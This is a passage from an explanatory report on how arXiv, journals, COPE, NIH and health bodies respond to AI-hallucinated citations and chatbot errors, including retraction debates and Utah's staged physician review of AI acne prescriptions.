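The penalty may also hurt newer researchers most. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with hallucinated references tended to have less experienced last authors. Many people in computer science follow new work through arXiv, so a year's ban could harm a doctoral student in that field more than a professor with an established reputation.

A chatbot's comment left in a paper is close to proof that nobody read the text properly, but a reference that software cannot find may be a real work with a garbled title. People also make mistakes, and an expert quoted in a Nature feature warns that human and machine errors "can often overlap". A person therefore needs to confirm the evidence before arXiv bans anyone.

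Dietterich argues that a hallucinated reference casts doubt on the whole paper, because authors who miss an error so easy to check may have missed others. Such a reference is a good reason to look at the paper more closely, but it does not prove that the results are wrong. Under the new rule, arXiv could have banned Topaz for a year if he had posted his own paper with a fabricated citation there.

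Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI tools for peer review, told Nature that researchers banned from arXiv will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this does not justify letting them post irresponsible work on arXiv, and that platforms need to work together. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

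How well bans would work depends on how many people are responsible. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, has "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If so, banning them could remove a lot of it. But fabricated references appear in small numbers across many papers, which suggests that many authors make occasional mistakes. For them, a warning or an automatic check at submission might work better than a ban.

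The ban also does not cover real papers cited for claims they do not support. In an informal test, Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools that search academic papers. Software flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real. An author who used such a tool could avoid a ban and still misrepresent every source. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a "bigger and more important problem" than nonexistent works.

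### Limits on the number of papers

arXiv has also tried to reduce the volume its moderators must handle. Since October 2026, each author has been able to submit no more than two new papers a month. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up.

The total still rose in October, to about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions might have risen even more without the cap. But the cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month, so it does not stop someone from posting one paper full of fabricated references.

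arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, saying that AI had written too many of them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that AI-generated text was more common in reviews than in other papers, but that there were almost six times as many AI-generated non-review papers as AI-generated reviews. Even if the rule removed every AI-generated review, about 85% of the AI-generated papers would remain. The rule could also halve the number of papers in one subfield, Computers and Society, partly by excluding reviews that people wrote themselves.

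Similarly, since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. It also does not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. Reviewers could use the time these limits save to check references, but nothing requires them to.

| Body | Disclosure of AI use | Who checks the content | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
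| ICMJE | In the cover letter and the paper | Authors | Corrective action, or a misconduct finding in some cases |
| COPE | In the methods section or similar | Authors | Retraction for undisclosed AI involvement |
| arXiv | Significant use, in the paper | Authors, with some screening by arXiv | One-year ban, then peer review before posting in some or all cases |
| ICLR | Any use of a language model | Authors | Rejection |

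### Should journals retract papers with fabricated references?

Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They write in a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit that authors are responsible for a paper's entire content, and that retraction might lead others to check their references more carefully.

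David Resnik, who studies research integrity at NIH, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper over a fabricated citation should depend on the citation's role in supporting the results. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper when fabricated references are central to its conclusions. He considers a correction more proportionate when only one or two incidental references are fabricated.

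A trial of a blood-pressure drug might cite one nonexistent paper for the statement that high blood pressure is common. The statement is true, and the trial's results do not depend on it. Bauchner and Rivara would retract the trial, while Resnik and Topaz would presumably correct it. Retracting it over a background sentence would discourage doctors from using sound evidence. A correction would remove the false reference and keep the results available, but it would do less to deter authors.

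A fake reference's role in a paper matters more than the number of fakes. If the same trial had cited one nonexistent study to justify its dose, the case for retraction would be much stronger. Hosseini makes a similar point about the *Lancet* audit, which did not separate references that effectively serve as data from less important ones.

In the urology paper from the *Lancet* audit, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Bauchner and Rivara would retract it, and Topaz gave it as an example of a paper that deserves retraction. Under Resnik's test, an editor would first have to establish what the 18 references support. They would probably be much of the evidence in a review article, but in a report of new surgical results they could all be in the introduction, with no direct effect on the results.

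Even then, so many fabricated references would give an editor good reason to doubt the rest of the paper. Dietterich's argument about trust is much more convincing here than when only one reference is fake. The editor could ask for the original data and retract the paper if the authors could not supply it.

| | One incidental fabricated reference | 18 of 30 fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Bauchner and Rivara | Retract | Retract |
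| Topaz | Correct | Retract |
| Resnik | Correct | Retract if the references support the results |

The two approaches would affect the published record very differently. Most of the affected papers in the audit had only one or two fabricated references. Automatic retraction would remove all of these papers, including any flagged by mistake. About 9% of the flags were wrong, so an editor who retracted a paper over one flagged reference without checking it would risk punishing an innocent author.

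COPE's guidelines do not fully settle the dispute over whether a fake reference warrants retraction. Its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) advised editors to consider retraction if they had clear evidence that the findings were unreliable. One fake background reference would rarely provide that evidence. The 2025 revision also recommends retraction for misrepresentation, including "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. An author might therefore get a correction for one incidental fake if they disclosed using a chatbot, but could face retraction if they hid it.

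This gives authors a reason to be honest, but editors would need to use judgement, because so few authors disclose AI use that a strict reading could justify retracting many accurate papers. When an investigation is likely to take several months, COPE advises editors to publish an expression of concern, which warns readers before the final decision.

Retraction can also affect an author's career. India's main research funder, the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, will soon require applicants to declare any retractions, according to Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*. Institutions with many retractions will also lose marks in the country's university ranking. An author whose paper was retracted because they missed one incidental fabrication would have to declare it, as would an author who invented patients. Clear retraction notices would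 help funders distinguish these cases.

Journals do not usually decide whether an author committed misconduct. PLOS leaves that judgement to the author's institution, and its head of publication ethics, Renee Hoch, told Retraction Watch that the definition of misconduct includes intent. US federal rules also cover recklessness but exclude honest error. Under those rules, a university would have to decide whether failing to look up a chatbot's references was reckless or merely careless. That failure may be harder to excuse in 2026 than in early 2023, because the risk is better known.

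### Guidance for clinical use

ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. In one of its examples, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. The ranking is a judgement about which risks deserve attention and does not estimate how many patients chatbots have injured. ECRI recommends that hospitals train clinicians to use AI, set up committees to oversee it and regularly audit its performance.

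In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle text, images and other data. It warns that automation bias could lead clinicians and patients to overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed. One of its more than 40 recommendations is that independent auditors assess these models after release when they are used on a large scale. WHO cannot enforce this, so enforcement depends on national governments.

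Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

That condition assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when that basis is weak. The CORA study gives reason to doubt this, because citations that did not support CORA's wrong answers still misled physicians who could read the cited passages. Showing the evidence is better than hiding it, but clinicians may still misjudge it.

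### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing human review that becomes less strict over time. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions in the state for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

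A physician must approve every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but in the second, the patient may already have started the treatment. That risk is reasonable for a short list of acne creams, since most mistakes should be mild and reversible. It would be much harder to justify for a drug that can cause serious harm after one dose.

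The stages can also show how often the AI makes mistakes, but 100 patients are too few to reveal rare ones reliably. If each patient gets one prescription, errors occur independently, and 1% of prescriptions are unsafe, there is a 63% chance of at least one unsafe prescription among the first 100. If the physician notices only half of the unsafe prescriptions, the chance of finding any falls to 39%.

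| Share of prescriptions that are unsafe | Chance of finding one in 100 if the physician notices all | Chance if the physician notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% |

Finding no errors in the first stage would therefore rule out a very poor system, but not one that harms one patient in a thousand. Even a physician who noticed every error would have only a 39% chance of finding one that rare by the 500th patient.

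It is plausible to assume that physicians notice half of the AI's errors, since participants in Choudhury's study accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations. Physicians in Utah may do better with a few familiar acne treatments. They would probably catch more errors if, for some patients, they examined the information and chose a treatment before seeing the AI's decision, because seeing it first could influence their review.

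### Has any rule reduced errors?

No published study appears to have shown that any of these rules reduces errors, and there has been little time to test the newest ones. The *Lancet* audit ended in mid-February 2026, weeks after ICMJE's new section appeared and three months before arXiv announced its ban. Authors' existing responsibility for their references did not prevent the rate of fabrication from rising about twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026, though the rate might have risen even faster without it.

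To tell whether the ban worked, researchers would have to compare arXiv with similar preprint servers that did not introduce one. Fabricated references on arXiv could fall after May 2026 even without the ban, because newer models produce fewer of them.

There is more direct evidence that checks before publication work. The organisers' check at ACL 2026 kept more than 100 papers with nonexistent references out of the proceedings, though this does not show that authors became more careful.

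Human review therefore suits some of these tasks better than others. A person can usually find out in a few minutes whether a cited work exists, but reviewers often skip this check, as many admitted in the *GhostCite* survey. A journal could solve much of this problem by assigning the check to a named member of staff and giving them software to find suspicious entries.

Clinical advice is harder to review because there is often no record to look up. A clinician has to judge whether the advice suits the patient and whether anything is missing. Trials with planted errors show that even trained doctors often fail to do this. Making clinicians legally responsible may encourage more care, but it does not give them the time or knowledge to find errors. Hospitals that depend on human review could test it by occasionally adding known errors to simulated cases and counting how many their clinicians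 catch.
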